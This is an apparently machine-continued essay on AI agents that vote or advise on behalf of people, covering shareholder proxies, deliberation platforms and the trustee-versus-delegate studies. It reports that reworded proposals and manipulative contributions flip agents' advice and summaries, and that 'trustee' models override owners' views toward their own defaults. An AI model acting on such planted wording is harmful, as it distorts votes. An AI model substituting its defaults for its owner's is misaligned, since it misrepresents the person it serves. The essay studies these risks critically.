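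Hall and colleagues conclude that an agent needs information about what its owner would fight for and what they would trade away. Almost none of these agents had it. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game, so an agent lost nothing real by wasting them. To separate bad bargaining from bad representation, the class could have had the same agents vote on the same proposals without deals, then repeated both versions many times. Hall and colleagues say they would need perhaps twenty more runs, with different rules, to learn which features of the chamber mattered.

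Hall and colleagues also mention a more encouraging case, Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents for 69 employees made 186 deals for goods worth about $4,000, and the employees were generally satisfied. But satisfaction is weak evidence of a good bargain. In other negotiation experiments they cite, weaker models left people worse off, and those people often didn't notice.

### Advice that depends on the wording

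An agent that only gives advice leaves the decision to its owner, but others can still influence what it recommends. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall tested this with two agents. One was the personal delegate that had advised him to oppose a shareholder proposal at Microsoft. The other, built on Claude Sonnet 4, imitated Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). ISS and its rival Glass Lewis together control over 90 percent of the market for advice on shareholder votes.

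Hall wrote instructions based on ISS's principles and compared the agent's recommendations on 35 real proposals with ISS's own. With the right instructions, they agreed on more than 90 percent (at least 32). Hall doesn't report testing the final instructions on other proposals. If he chose the wording that worked best on these 35, agreement on new proposals would probably be lower. He also gives no baseline, such as how often ISS supports proposals of each type.

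The rate of agreement changed noticeably with small changes in the instructions, such as emphasising long-term value for shareholders rather than accountability to everyone a company affects. Whoever writes the instructions therefore makes political choices, even if the model applies the instructions consistently. A personal proxy has the same problem when it turns a long conversation with Keller into a short summary of her values.

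Hall then altered the text of proposals to influence the agents. His personal delegate reversed its advice on the Microsoft proposal, and the imitation of ISS reversed its advice on one controversial proposal. The ISS instructions still made the agent harder to sway than the same kind of agent without them.

These attacks matter for fidelity because held-out votes only measure accuracy on ordinary texts. An opponent can keep rewriting a proposal until the agent misjudges it, so an agent with 95 percent accuracy on ordinary bills may do much worse on proposals rewritten this way. If many people use the same model, these errors can also change the result of a vote. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a measure and everyone votes by proxy. If opponents find wording that turns one in twenty of the supporters' proxies against the measure, support falls to 49.4 percent and it fails.

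Gudiño-Rosero studied a similar risk in group discussions, using Llama 3.1 8B to summarise the opinions of small groups in Britain. Contributions written to manipulate the model changed the stance of 57.9 percent of its summaries. Defences including a filter and further training reduced this to 20.2 percent, but they also changed the stance of 15 percent of the summaries when there was no attack.

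Hall recommends treating an AI system as one adviser among several, and warning users when small changes in wording would reverse its advice. A tester can measure this sensitivity by giving an agent several fair descriptions of the same proposal and counting how often its recommendation changes. The test would catch fragile recommendations, but it would not cover every text that a determined opponent might write.

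### When the proxy uses its own judgment

A proxy might also deliberately depart from its owner's views, as Burke's trustee would, because it judges that another vote would serve the owner better. Fulay and colleagues compared trustees with delegates in experiments published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each of the next six five-year periods. The total for each answer was

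U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the trustee voted for the answer with the higher total. The weight α says how much the future counts. Suppose a model gives a yes vote scores of 40, 50, 60, 65, 65 and 65, and a no vote 55 in every period. With α = 1, yes wins by 345 to 330. With α = 0.5, no wins by 108 to 94. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term score for each answer.

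On contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes of all four models toward their own defaults:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 percent | 72 percent |
| Claude Haiku | 65 percent | 78 percent |
| GPT-4o | 63 percent | 83 percent |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 percent | 73 percent |

The shift was largest on questions such as universal health care, where 63 to 65 percent of delegate votes matched the default, compared with 96 to 100 percent of trustee votes. Votes on immigration, state pensions, housing for homeless people and eating less meat also moved toward the default in every model. Results were mixed on the minimum wage, abortion, prison sentences and diversity in hiring. On hiring, for instance, agreement with the default rose from 63 to 89 percent for GPT-4o but fell from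 57 to 26 percent for Claude Haiku.

The votes the models cast on behalf of Republicans changed most. They matched the default 19 percent of the time when the models acted as delegates and 62 percent when they acted as trustees. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent. The gap between the parties therefore shrank from 73 points to 24, so the trustees' votes reflected much less of the political difference between the people they represented. Votes on behalf of people earning under $50,000 also moved further toward the default than votes on behalf of people earning over $100,000.

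The same method had a more desirable effect on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But every model's default already matched the expert view on all of these questions, so the experiment can't show whether the expert view or the default caused the change. A better test would use questions on which a model's default contradicts the experts.

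Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from imaginary voters whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees served anyone's interests. Testing with real voters would settle the first question but not the second. Suppose two trustees each depart from Keller's actual vote on 20 of 100 held-out proposals. Both score 80 percent, even if one noticed consequences she would care about if she knew of them and the other followed its own default. A trustee could score 100 percent only by acting as a delegate and never overruling her.

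To test a trustee, a researcher could record Keller's votes, give her time and balanced information about each proposal, and have her vote again. If the trustee predicted her second votes better than a delegate did, that would be evidence of useful judgment. Her second votes would still depend on who chose the information. They also wouldn't test the trustee's estimates of her welfare over thirty years, because nobody can observe her life both with and without a policy. It would help to ask her whether she wants a proxy to overrule her, and on which subjects.

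### Habermolt and the right to correct an agent

Most of these experiments gave people no way to correct their agents after a vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where users can do so. Each user's agent interviews them and saves what it learns as text. It then regularly checks for open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. In each discussion, it writes an opinion, ranks other agents' proposals for a joint statement, and may add a proposal of its own. The website combines the agents' rankings to choose the winning statement.

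Users can edit the saved text, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent has written. They can also withdraw the opinion. The website then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026 the website's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the opinions within each discussion were, but didn't directly measure whether they matched users' views. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting users began with the same phrase. A longer saved text didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

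This looks like compression, and interviews on the topic seem to reduce it. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions followed such an interview, and users who complete one may already have more distinctive views. Similar wording can also hide different positions, since "we should ban this" and "we shouldn't ban this" share most of their words.

Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website itself had ever revised one of their agent's opinions. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A tester could find out by showing users a random sample of their agents' opinions and asking whether they agree. Users' corrections usually changed what the agent would write in future, but its earlier opinions in similar discussions stayed the same. An agent that writes many opinions can therefore leave its owner with many errors to fix by hand.

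Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, suspect that people don't check their agents when a discussion has no consequences. They also warn that an interview can create the opinion it is supposed to record. A parent may lean toward banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. They add that even an accurate prediction doesn't give an agent a mandate to act.

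### Swiss lawmakers who delegated nothing

Gudiño-Rosero avoids the question of a mandate by not letting agents decide how to vote. The thesis builds agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using the lawmakers' public records from 2003 to 2023. For 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, each agent explained its lawmaker's position, starting from the lawmaker's real vote. Another agent combined the explanations from each party's agents into a short party statement, then revised it over five rounds of feedback.

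The study counted a party's internal faction as represented by a statement if the faction's agents rated the statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average. The final statements represented clearly more factions than the party's press release on 10 of 12 projects for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist party Die Mitte, but only 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

The comparison favours the generated statements, because the agents that rated them had also suggested the revisions. GPT-4o mini simulated the lawmakers, and its ratings were more reliable for some parties than for others. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for Die Mitte and 0.22 for the People's Party. The good result for Die Mitte therefore depends partly on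 agents that may not represent its members well, although it persisted when the ratings were based on the speeches instead of the agents' records.

A press release also has a different purpose, since a party often wants to appear united. Gudiño-Rosero points out that a statement acceptable to every faction can hide disagreements that voters need to know about. The lawmakers took no part in correcting their agents, so the study shows more about what a party might learn from its own records than about how a representative could delegate work to software.

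### Are shareholder votes a good place to start?

Shareholder votes avoid some of these difficulties. Each proposal is a written text with a yes-or-no answer, and similar proposals return every year. The proxy doesn't have to trade votes, so it doesn't need to know most of its owner's priorities. Many small investors don't vote. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) gives their turnout as about 30 percent, compared with 77 percent for institutions. In their proposal for AI shareholder representatives, Fulay and colleagues argue that even people who hand their votes to software could therefore gain influence.

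Simpler forms of automatic voting are already spreading. In September 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, cleared programmes at Tesla and Goldman Sachs in which small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board. The activist investor James McRitchie called the design "blatantly one-sided" and wants shareholders to be able to base their instructions on their own priorities. Companies don't have to offer that. Later SEC guidance does allow a programme, under some conditions, to let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, and that third party could presumably be an AI adviser.

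Mutual funds are giving investors more choice too. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the number of investors choosing a voting policy through Vanguard rose from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year. The 2 percent participation in Vanguard's early pilot is therefore a poor guide to current interest. But weighted by assets, 38 percent of the choices went to a policy of following the company's board and 28 percent to the fund's own policy. Many investors may be content to defer to someone else, or may find the other options no closer to their views.

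JPMorgan's Proxy IQ shows how different an AI voting system can be from a personal proxy. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first system to replace outside voting advisers at a major asset manager. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that it analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings and gives recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers. Neither account suggests that it models each client's views.

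The strongest objection to personal shareholder proxies concerns accountability. An investment adviser who votes a client's shares must do so for the client's benefit, a principle that Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces to a 1988 government letter. But it isn't clear who would answer for a vote that an AI representative got wrong. Fulay and colleagues propose telling investors about each vote, with reasons, and letting them correct their agents. Habermolt offered something similar, and few people used it. Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, also complains that a few advisory firms gained power over companies without owning any shares. Hall fears that a few AI systems could gain the same power, and that companies and activists would write proposals to suit them.

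Proxies could also represent some groups of investors less accurately, in which case a larger turnout could make the result less representative. Investors might stop following the companies they own, though this objection is weaker where most never did. Fulay and colleagues also discuss an alternative in which about 150 randomly chosen investors would study the issues and write guidelines for the fund. This assembly could show what investors think after deliberating, but the millions who weren't chosen would have almost no part in it.

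These objections are good reasons to begin with advice. In a pilot, investors would vote on a sample of proposals before seeing their agent's recommendation, so that the agent couldn't influence the votes used to judge it. Shareholders submitted 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, so the pilot might have to include companies the investors don't own. The agent would also have to predict each investor's votes better than the voting policy that investor would choose from the fund's menu, which is the shareholder's equivalent of the party-line baseline. If the agent can't predict where Keller would depart from that policy, she has little reason to hand over her vote.
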